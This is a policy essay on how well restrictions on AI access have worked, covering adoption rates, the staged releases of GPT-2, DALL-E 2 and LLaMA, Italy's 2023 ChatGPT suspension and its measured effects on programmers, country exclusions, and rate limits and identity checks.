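Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* counts more than 1.2 billion people who had used AI tools within three years, and calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history. That total includes people who tried a tool and never used it again. People could also reach AI assistants on phones and computers they already owned, an advantage that electricity and the early internet lacked. Even so, Anthropic found in an earlier Economic Index report that AI adoption was following the familiar pattern of concentration in a few places and tasks, but faster than twentieth-century technologies had.

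Better models seem to bring in users, which is some evidence against a theory that treats capability as secondary. Use in South Korea rose from 30.7% of working-age people in the second half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft links the country's surge to GPT-5, which handled Korean much better than earlier models. In Japan, where use has also grown quickly, the accuracy of successive models on professional examinations rose from about 51% to over 90%. National policies took effect there over the same period, so better language ability may not explain all of the growth.

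The two cases are compatible if one separates individuals from organisations. An individual can start using an assistant in a minute, and in late 2025 about half of Americans used generative AI outside work. A hospital or an insurer has to choose a supplier, protect its records, satisfy a regulator and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive for organisations but weaker for anything a person can do alone.

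### What slow adoption means for a restriction

Suppose an insurer needs two years to introduce AI into its claims department, and a developer holds back its newest model for six months. The insurer will finish six months late if it can do nothing until that model arrives, but it may finish on time if it can choose software and train staff using last year's model. The restriction therefore gives the insurer's employees, customers and regulators at most six months beyond the two years they already had to prepare. For harms that build up as organisations change, such as the loss of clerical jobs, this is a small addition. A restriction may add proportionally more time where individuals adopt AI quickly, as when students use it to write essays, but only if no comparable assistant remains available.

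Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can give people valuable time to shape a technology's effects. They object when the goal is to preserve the status quo, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put more weight on making society resilient than on restricting access to them.

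It is harder to tell whether institutions have used the natural lag to prepare. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) covers Microsoft's 2026 Work Trend Index, a survey of people who use AI at work. Worldwide, 58% said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier, but only 26% thought their leaders were clearly aligned on AI strategy. In Singapore, which has one of the highest rates of use in the world, 78% saw an urgent need to adapt and 24% thought their leaders were aligned, so heavy use alone evidently does not lead to a plan. However, employees' opinions of their leaders are weak evidence of what employers did with the time, and the survey does not show what schools and regulators did.

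Businesses have become better at forecasting their use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, according to TechInformed, American businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, which was close to the actual result. A business that can forecast its own use six months ahead has some time to train staff and write rules, though the forecasts don't show how many did.

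### When a few users are enough

These averages are nearly useless for judging a danger that needs only a few capable people. A criminal group of five that uses AI to break into company networks would not change any national average. It doesn't need approval from a purchasing department or regulator, and it can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten.

Skilled groups such as software developers can increase their use of AI much faster than the population as a whole. Microsoft counted 83,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) associated with AI agents on GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold increase in ten months. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of the world's working-age people using AI grew by less than a fifth. These developers were overwhelmingly doing legitimate work, but hackers use many of the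 same skills and tools.

Attackers may also be less constrained by the bottleneck at Anthropic, where employees have to read what their agents produce to judge whether it is good. An attempted break-in is easier to judge because it either gains access or fails. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones, and much of hacking has easily checked results. An attacker with a year of practice on older models can also put a new one to use on the day it becomes available.

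Defenders mostly work inside organisations, which tend to adopt AI slowly. A bank's security team may need approval to run a new model on the bank's systems, then more time to test each repair before installing it. Releasing a model to everyone on the same day would therefore give attackers a head start. For models that are useful for cyberattacks, giving defenders access a few months before anyone else can matter a great deal.

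## GPT-2, DALL-E 2 and LLaMA: early gated releases and the copies that followed

OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 and its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, only to approved researchers. Each time, the public could get the same model or a comparable one while the developer was still restricting access.

### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

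On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could continue an opening sentence coherently for a page or more. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it often did badly on technical ones. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained OpenAI's fear that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company therefore published only a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size, and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

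OpenAI did not expect the restriction to last. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish their copy. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give AI researchers time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it was unsure the decision was right, and promised to revisit the subject in six months. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of the field, later described a more ambitious aim, saying OpenAI wanted time for bias testing, for preparations against misuse and for society to get used to large language models.

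In May, OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter model and began to call its approach "staged release". It judged that many others could already train a model of that quality, so publishing it would add little to what they could do. It also shared the two larger models with chosen partners. It published text samples from all four sizes, about 250,000 for each model and setting, so that outsiders could practise telling machine text from human text. The 774-million-parameter model followed in August, and Synced (2019) reported the release of the full model, with its code and weights, on 5 November.

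### What the partners studied between the steps

By August, OpenAI had arranged for four research organisations to analyse the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full model. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still work after someone fine-tunes the model on a particular subject.

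In the first credibility study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell imitated how a propaganda office might work. A person generated texts with GPT-2 and periodically selected some to show to readers. In one group, according to OpenAI, 72% of readers judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. Without a person selecting the texts, the model would probably have done worse. In a post announcing the release of a language model, OpenAI wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing them.

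Cornell researchers later asked people to score the credibility of text from different sizes of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two, 0.19 points, as a reason to publish the full model. But OpenAI had already published the 774-million model in August, and comparing the two could not show that either was safe to publish. If a developer compares each new model only with the last one released, small increases in capability can add up to a large one.

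The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist texts, and the resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. Detectors were not very accurate on the generated text, but they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI built its own detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to distinguish GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. The detector caught about 95% of the full model's texts, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in everyday use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The difference matters a great deal when most text is human-written. Suppose 1% of a million posts are machine-written, and a detector is right about 95% of posts of either kind. It will correctly flag 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about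 84% of the posts it flags will be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about 9% will be.

OpenAI concluded that detectors would have to work alongside human judgement, public education and information about where a text came from. It published its detector anyway, while conceding that adversaries could use it to practise evading detection. Its work on bias was at an earlier stage. OpenAI tested the model for gender, racial and religious bias and described the results in a model card, a short document on a model's known weaknesses, but it did not consider these tests comprehensive.

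In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use might change its release plan for GPT-2, but it did not name a result that would do so. Middlebury's finding that extremists could adapt the model evidently did not change the plan. By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

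### Two students and $50,000 of computing

Other people could build GPT-2 well before OpenAI released the full model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an unfunded undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich announced plans to publish a 1.5-billion-parameter version on 1 July 2019 unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to. The student had already released a model slightly larger than the largest OpenAI had published at the time. But in August, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model, although it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

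Several other organisations had also limited their releases. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided against releasing a large GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of Grover, a similar model they had built to study fake news and its detection. The start-up AI21 Labs released its text generator only in a size that OpenAI and the Grover team had already made public. These developers kept the capability from spreading further for a few months, probably partly because of OpenAI's example and its private conversations.

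The restraint ended later that August, when a team at Brown University published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that two master's students with no experience of language modelling trained it. They adapted code released by the Grover team but had to rebuild the training data, because OpenAI had published little about how it prepared its own. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted up. They then removed duplicates, very short pages and anything not in English. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard datasets they tested.

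Gokaslan and colleagues put the cost of their GPT-2 copy at about $50,000 at cloud prices, and noted that slower methods would cost much less. Google supplied the computing. The students had tried several times, without success, to ask GPT-2's developers about technical details. Their dataset, OpenWebText, outlasted their model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading the dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

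They said they published because so many people could replicate GPT-2 that withholding one more copy would protect nobody, and because large language models were the best available tools for detecting text from other such models. Cohen argued that OpenAI's policy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's own results partly support this, since its detectors became more accurate when trained on the output of larger models. The samples OpenAI published in May helped with this research, but testing a detector against a fine-tuned version of the largest model required the weights. Until late August, only OpenAI's partners and the few groups with replicas had them.

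The replica limited the useful delay to about six months. Anyone could download a full-size version of GPT-2 from late August, about ten weeks before OpenAI lifted its restriction. By November, developers had released even larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that others would have an example of a complete staged release.

### Precaution or publicity

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some AI researchers considered the restriction a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. In February, the digital rights group EFF had objected that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried its own risks. The online magazine The Gradient published both an appeal to OpenAI to release the model and an opposing essay, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that AI research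 could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released.

Critics charged that OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 was a bid for publicity. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that developers of much more powerful systems would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI had to create them itself because none existed. This explains why a company might practice on a fairly harmless model, but it does not refute the charge, because the practice can also bring good publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, approved of the gradual release but doubted that it had needed "all the fanfare".

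OpenAI's later conduct counts somewhat in its favour, because it published awkward findings, including the weakness of its detector, and continued the staged release after the replica had removed most of its practical effect. Its account of the plan was less consistent. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months, but in November it wrote that it had followed its "original staged release plan".

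GPT-2's nine-month staged release helped researchers learn how credible machine-written text was and how well it could be detected, and it set a precedent that other developers followed for a while. But it provided little defence against misuse. The best detector was too inaccurate to use alone, and as far as these studies show, the public was no better prepared for machine-written text in November than in February. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, seems about right that the staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but was potentially valuable as a precedent.

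A weakness of the precedent was that OpenAI chose the researchers who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them instead, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they reported something unflattering.

Five years later, Clark, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that OpenAI's claims about safety and policy had been "very confident". In a passage from the essay reproduced in the programmer Simon Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark compares forecasts about AI to financial trading, where somebody can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of timing it correctly. A delay of a few months is a poor remedy for a danger that arrives years later, when the model is also much cheaper to copy. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for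 $20* (Willison, 2024) describes training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on eight specialised chips.

### DALL-E 2 and the end of its waiting list

DALL-E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, never published its weights, and decided who could use it. In spring 2022 it started with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. It then admitted 1,000 people a week, a rate at which admitting a million would have taken about 19 years.

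On 20 July 2022, OpenAI announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* that it would invite a million people from the waiting list over the following weeks. (OpenAI's later timeline puts this step in June.) New users received 50 free credits in the first month and 15 each month after. Each credit covered one request, which usually returned four images, and users could buy more credits.

By then OpenAI had competition. Midjourney, a rival image service, had opened its beta to the public in mid-July, as *OpenAI removes DALL-E waitlist, allowing anyone to sign up, and tests API* (2022) recounts. In late August, Stability AI officially published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which had already leaked during the hosted phase. People could run the model on a home computer with a good graphics card. Its developers had trained it independently of DALL-E 2, although they used CLIP, a model for matching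 images with text that OpenAI had published.

OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 28 September, about five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release and less than six months after the first preview. By then, more than 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day with DALL-E. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) mentions no competitor and credits the change to lessons from real use. The company said it had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, violent and other prohibited images, and had built new ways to detect and stop misuse.

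The timing suggests that competition caused the decision, though this is uncertain. Rivals had certainly reduced the value of the waitlist. In *What You May Have Missed #3*, Alberto Romero (2022), who writes a newsletter on AI, told readers that most of them already had access to DALL-E or were using an alternative, and that DALL-E was less attractive than it had been in April.

On the other hand, OpenAI had begun its largest expansion in July, before anyone could download Stable Diffusion. It had also given almost the same explanation in November 2021, when it removed the waiting list for its language model GPT-3 and attributed the step to progress on safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). That list had lasted about 17 months, roughly three times as long as DALL-E's. OpenAI may have moved faster with DALL-E because of its rivals, or because it had more experience and computing power. Most likely, it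 was going to open DALL-E anyway and competition brought the date forward, but none of its announcements confirms this.

The waiting list gave OpenAI time to make DALL-E 2 safer. Before expanding access in July, it began rejecting uploaded photographs with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. It also changed how the system handled prompts such as "CEO" so that the people in the pictures were more varied. OpenAI let users upload photographs of faces again on 19 September and dropped the list nine days later, but it still blocked attempts to depict public figures.

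The filters protected people only from images made with DALL-E. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that DALL-E would not draw a realistic President Biden, whereas Midjourney and Stable Diffusion blocked less and could produce faces, pornography and much more macabre pictures. Someone who wanted a fake photograph of a politician had to wait perhaps four or five months, and there is little sign that newspapers, election officials or the people pictured used that time to prepare. They may even have had less time than OpenAI intended, because a preview that admits almost nobody still shows competitors that the technology is possible and that people want it. According to a news report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Will Remove Its Waitlist for DALL-E, Giving Anyone Immediate Access* (2022), DALL-E's introduction set off an explosion of image generators. Google and Meta quickly revealed similar systems,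 which they did not consider ready for the public, and start-ups went ahead.

### LLaMA: a week with approved researchers

Meta announced LLaMA in late February 2023. The family had four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, and performed as well as or better than some much larger ones, including GPT-3. Meta wanted researchers outside the big companies to be able to study such models closely, so it gave them the weights. It considered applications case by case from academic researchers and, Fortune (2023) reported, government organisations.

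On Friday 3 March, about a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download a file from one another, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Somebody also proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for the project. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then available to the public. Meta responded that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and that it still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness.

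Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought Meta had ended up in the worst possible position. He told CyberScoop that the model was still fairly closed to the public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". After the leak, a spammer could download the files, while universities and companies that respected Meta's terms still had to apply. Adapting LLaMA to specialised harmful tasks required technical skill, but people could use it for spam or disinformation straight away.

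Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked files contained a code identifying the person who had received them, which Meta had included to trace leakers. No other account confirms this, and Meta had apparently taken no action in the first few days. A tracing code works only as a deterrent, because it can help a company punish the person responsible but can't undo the leak.

Vetting becomes less reliable as the number of recipients grows, even if almost all of them are honest. If each recipient independently has a probability p of passing the files on, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is

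1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient had a 0.1% chance of leaking a model, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of a leak would be about 0.4% with four recipients and 63% with a thousand. Both figures are too low if each recipient is a laboratory where a dozen people can copy the file. OpenAI shared GPT-2's largest models with a few partners and drew up a legal agreement for doing so. Three months after the sharing began, nobody had published the full model, so giving weights to a few institutions under contract can work for a time. Meta was trying to supply a whole research community, and a group that large will probably include somebody who thinks the restriction is wrong or enjoys breaking it.

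The delay was too short to achieve anything, because nobody could have completed a study like Cornell's in a week, let alone used it to build a defence. Clark, who by then had co-founded Anthropic, warned in his newsletter that each widely distributed model gave somebody another chance to discover a dangerous ability. He saw a "race to the bottom" from maximum control of models to maximum diffusion, and thought Meta had a commercial reason to join it, because openness set the company apart from its rivals. In July 2023, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

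### Why it matters how a restriction ends

| Model | Restriction began | First public equivalent | How it arrived | Developer opened access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | After about 6 months | Independent replication | November 2019, with weights |
| DALL-E 2 | Spring 2022 | After about 3 to 5 months | Rivals' own models | September 2022, hosted only |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | After 12 days | Leak | August 2022, with weights |
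| LLaMA | February 2023 | After about a week | Leak | Successor only, July 2023 |

When a model leaks, anyone can immediately download the original without understanding how the developer made it. To replicate GPT-2, the students at Brown needed a published description of the model, another team's code, a new dataset and a large amount of donated computing, and their result was similar to GPT-2 but not identical. LLaMA's largest model would have been far harder to replicate because it had more than 40 times as many parameters. The leak therefore gave it to people who could not have built it themselves for a long time.

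Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping a model hosted, sharing the weights with fewer people, or guarding their servers better. OpenAI's hosted DALL-E 2 did not leak as LLaMA did. These measures don't stop another company from training its own model. Publishing less about methods may slow competitors down, but Stable Diffusion's developers needed only general research and a component that OpenAI had released more than a year earlier.

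Replication gives the original developer some warning. OpenAI predicted in February 2019 that others would copy GPT-2, and by August it was talking to several of the groups that had done so. A developer in that position can estimate how much time is left and plan defensive work accordingly, or try to persuade the other groups to wait. Every group with a copy has to agree, though, and the Brown team alone was enough to end the delay. LLaMA's leak came without warning, so anyone relying on Meta's restriction to prepare for misuse would have learned that it had failed only when the link appeared on 4chan.

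## Restricting AI by country

In spring 2023, people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks while people in neighbouring countries kept it, so researchers could estimate the effects by comparing the two groups. The closure was meant to enforce privacy law rather than to slow the spread of a dangerous capability, but the studies are still some of the best evidence on how a national restriction affects the people living under it.

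### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order against OpenAI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) recounts the allegations behind the order, including that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their personal data and had no legal basis for training models on it. ChatGPT also gave false information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it intended the service for people over 13.

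The order required OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law, OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to Italian users itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

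OpenAI and the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, met by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine measures as terms for reopening the service in Italy. OpenAI had to complete seven of them by 30 April. It had to explain publicly how it trained on personal data, and let people object to that use whether or not they had an account. It had to correct false statements about people or, where that was technically impossible, erase their data. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and it had to ask all users in Italy for their age. The other two measures, a plan for verifying ages and an information campaign in the Italian media, had deadlines in May.

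ChatGPT became available again in Italy on 28 April. By then, OpenAI had published an online opt-out form and an expanded privacy policy that people could read before registering, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) reported that OpenAI also promised a form that would let anyone in the EU object to the use of their data for training. Users outside Europe also received some of the new information, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

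### What happened to programmers

The best-known figure from the suspension is a 50% fall in programmers' output. It comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which tracked more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. The study compared the change in output in Italy with the change in Austria and France over the same days, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all three countries equally.

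The figure covers only releases (finished versions of a program that other people can install) by users who had listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. In this group, the chance of publishing a release on a given day averaged 2.4%, and the suspension cut it by 1.2 percentage points over the first two business days. The effect disappeared over the next three business days. Other measures of these users' output showed no clear change, nor did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

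Meanwhile, Italians' online searches for tools to bypass the block jumped on the first working day and subsided over the next three. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people lost a couple of days finding a workaround and then carried on as before. The timing of the searches is consistent with this, but search data can't show how many people regained access.

A year later the two economists replaced this paper with a larger one that had a quite different result. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on either side of the closure. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of people's output, except that Italians became nearly a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or a request) on a given day.

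Less experienced users, who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, even seemed to benefit. They were about 10% more likely to do some productive work on each of the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the likely reason is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions and beginners struggled to spot them, though they allow that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction. Models have become far better at programming since, so this result is a poor guide to what a similar closure would do now.

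The longest study points the other way. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks: eight before the suspension, four during it and four after. Their measure of productivity counts new projects, changes to code, and proposals to change other people's code. After adjustments for individual users and public holidays, the result amounts to

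(Italy during ÷ Italy before) ÷ (France and Portugal during ÷ France and Portugal before) = 0.936

Italian output was therefore 6.4% lower than it would otherwise have been. Output among novices, the quarter of users who had joined most recently, dropped by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users' output did not change significantly. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though the statistical evidence for that is weaker.

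These averages include people who had never used ChatGPT. As a hypothetical example, if a quarter of Italian programmers had been using it, a 6.4% average loss would mean those users lost about 26% of their output.

The economists found that beginners did better without ChatGPT, while Bonabi and colleagues found that they did worse. Bonabi and colleagues think that the economists' four days were too few to show the real effect. But the largest fall in their own weekly estimates, about 8%, came in the first week, the same week the economists studied, which casts some doubt on this explanation. The difference in what the teams measured may matter more. The economists recorded whether somebody did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues added up how much they did. A beginner without ChatGPT might work on more days and still write less code. The two teams also used different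 cutoffs for who counted as a beginner.

In the same weekly estimates, output was close to normal in the second and third weeks but about 7% down again in the fourth, which doesn't fit the idea that everybody found a way around the block within days. There is also little sign that programmers switched to another product. GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as the user types, remained available throughout, but Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in projects whether or not Copilot supported the language they were written in. They also say that no rival general assistant had officially launched in Europe by then, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky describe Claude and Google's Bard as still accessible.

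Together, the studies suggest that the closure prevented some use for a month, mostly among people with the least experience. A restriction meant to stop skilled attackers should instead mostly affect experienced people.

### Scientists in countries that never had access

Italy's programmers had little time to adjust, but scientists in China, Russia and Iran have had years, because OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in those countries. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT use in these scientists' papers.

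Their method relied on early versions of ChatGPT overusing certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". They had ChatGPT polish abstracts that scientists had written before it existed, then trained four standard text classifiers to distinguish the originals from the polished versions. They counted an abstract as assisted if the classifiers' average probability of AI help was above one half. On 70 published abstracts whose authors had declared AI help, mixed with older ones written without it, the method beat two commercial detectors. Finally, they ran it on tens of thousands of preprints, papers that researchers post online before a journal has accepted them.

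By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China as written with ChatGPT's help, compared with 11% from countries with legal access. Before ChatGPT appeared, it had flagged only 2% to 5% of papers in either group, and the share was no higher overall in countries without legal access. False positives, such as non-native speakers' English being mistaken for ChatGPT's, therefore can't explain the gap of 11 percentage points.

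Other language models might explain part of the gap. Bao and colleagues note that Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major model legal in China, opened to the general public only at the end of August 2023, after the gap had appeared. They add that ChatGPT attracted about 90% of Google searches for such tools, but this is weak evidence about China, which blocks Google. To be sure which model people were using, they also looked separately at the weeks before 6 February 2023, when ChatGPT had no real competitor, and found no significant difference between countries with and without access.

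That early comparison is not very informative because there was so little use to compare. In biology and medicine, the classifier flagged roughly 3% of papers from countries with access, barely more than the 2% it had flagged by mistake before ChatGPT launched. A restriction that halved real use in those weeks could easily have gone unnoticed.

Differences in demand are a harder problem. Scientists who must publish in a foreign language gain more from a tool that polishes English, so Chinese use might have been higher still without the restriction. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again higher where ChatGPT was unavailable, by about 2 percentage points over the whole period. But more than 80% of the papers from excluded countries came from China, so this mostly compares China with its neighbours,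 which differ from it in many ways besides access to ChatGPT. Scientists with legal access may also have used it for tasks that leave no trace in an abstract.

The study therefore can't rule out that the restriction had some effect, but it does show that the restriction failed to keep use low. More than a fifth of Chinese preprints contained signs of a product that nobody in China could legally use. People had started selling workarounds soon after ChatGPT's launch.

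Bao and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how far this applies outside science. A scientist can polish an abstract with a single request, so getting through once is enough. A company that wants to build a product on the model needs a constant connection, and a provider can detect heavy traffic much more easily. On 9 July 2024, after repeatedly detecting requests to its API from China, OpenAI began taking further steps to block users in unsupported territories.

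### Late launches and closed markets

AI products have mostly been delayed in Europe rather than withheld. Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's arrival there to 13 July 2023, about five months after Google announced it, and Claude's to May 2024, more than a year after its first release. Google had planned to launch Bard in Europe in June but postponed because Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies in the EU, said it had received too little information about privacy.

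In June 2024, Meta put off the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, after the same commission asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. A limited version followed in March 2025. Apple blamed a competition law, the EU's Digital Markets Act, when it announced in June 2024 that it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from the EU. They reached European iPhones at the end of March 2025, about five months after American ones. The law may not be the only reason for the delay, since the same software update also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, which Apple would have needed time for anyway.

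None of these companies said it was waiting for Europeans to prepare for a dangerous capability. In 2026, governments and developers also began to exclude people on security grounds. A US order in June barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic left many firms out of Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders.

Outright exclusions have no end date. In 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky listed China, Russia, Iran, Eritrea, North Korea and Saudi Arabia among the countries without ChatGPT. Google excluded China, Russia and Iran from its Gemini assistant. In September 2025, Anthropic went further and barred companies more than half owned by firms based in countries it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. It cited legal and security risks. The ownership rule covers foreign subsidiaries that a rule based only on location could miss.

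### What people gained by waiting

Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT did lead to some changes. The Garante had told OpenAI exactly what it must do to return, and OpenAI did enough to return within 17 days. But the changes concerned personal data, and none of the nine measures dealt with fraud, malicious code or any other misuse of ChatGPT's capabilities. Even the age check was weak at first, since it accepted whatever age a user typed in.

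Investigating and fining OpenAI was slower and achieved less. In December 2024, the authority announced a €15 million fine after finding that OpenAI had trained on personal data without an adequate legal basis, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The court ruled only on jurisdiction, without examining the alleged infringements, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). The annulment also cancelled a public awareness campaign that the authority had ordered along with the fine, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the authority's decision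 as the only final one of its kind under the GDPR. OpenAI evidently responded faster to the threat of losing a national market than to a fine it could contest.

The later European delays had mixed results. Google gave users more information and more control over their data before launching Bard in Europe. Meta launched its assistant without training it on EU users' data, but began that training a few months later, with a form for people who objected. Apple's customers seem to have received largely the same features, only later.

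The restrictions hurt some people more than others. Novice programmers lost the most in Bonabi and colleagues' study, and they had the least expertise to fall back on. Employees of cautious organisations were probably also worse off than people working at home because, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, many employers forbid the tools that people use to get around a block. Scientists may have lost less. Bao and colleagues found that biology and medicine preprints with signs of ChatGPT's help ranked about two percentiles higher in views and downloads, but found no significant difference in citations or in the standing of the journals that later published them.

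Excluding a country can also bring customers to competitors. Ernie Bot had a market of more than a billion people where its strongest foreign rival, ChatGPT, was not sold. American companies' restrictions do not fully explain this, because the Chinese government had told technology companies not to offer ChatGPT and wanted domestic models regardless.

National restrictions also do little against published weights. In January 2025, Italy's Garante ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, much as ChatGPT had gone offline there two years earlier. This time, though, anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model or use a copy hosted by another company.

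## Rate limits, usage caps and price

A rate limit caps how much people can use a hosted model, whereas a national closure shuts out everyone in a country. Price has a similar effect to a rate limit on anyone with a budget. Providers routinely use both, mostly for commercial reasons, but together they may have reduced AI use more than any restriction that a company or government adopted as a precaution.

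### How a limit works

Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for programmers who use the company's API, names the method behind its caps: the token bucket. Each account has a bucket of permits. A request uses up one permit, and the provider adds new ones at a steady rate until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the provider refuses further requests until it has refilled a little. If the bucket holds B permits and refills at r permits a minute, the account can make at most

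B + rt

requests in t minutes. The size of the bucket matters for short bursts, but over a day the refill rate decides nearly everything. With B = 100 and r = 50, an account can make 100 + 50 × 1,440 = 72,100 requests a day. Nobody typing questions by hand would notice such a limit, though a program that sends requests automatically could reach it.

Providers count text as well as requests. They measure text in units that are also called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Anthropic sets separate caps on requests, on text sent to the model and on text the model produces, and an account has to stop when it reaches any of them.

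A thousand accounts with the limit in the example could make 72.1 million requests a day. A per-account limit therefore restrains total use only if accounts are scarce, and checking identities is one way to make them so. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for a government-issued identity document, business records or both before it opens certain models and features, and one person can verify only one account or organisation. Somebody who wanted a thousand verified accounts would need a thousand willing people with valid documents. But the check covers only some products, and an organisation that fails it keeps the access it already had.

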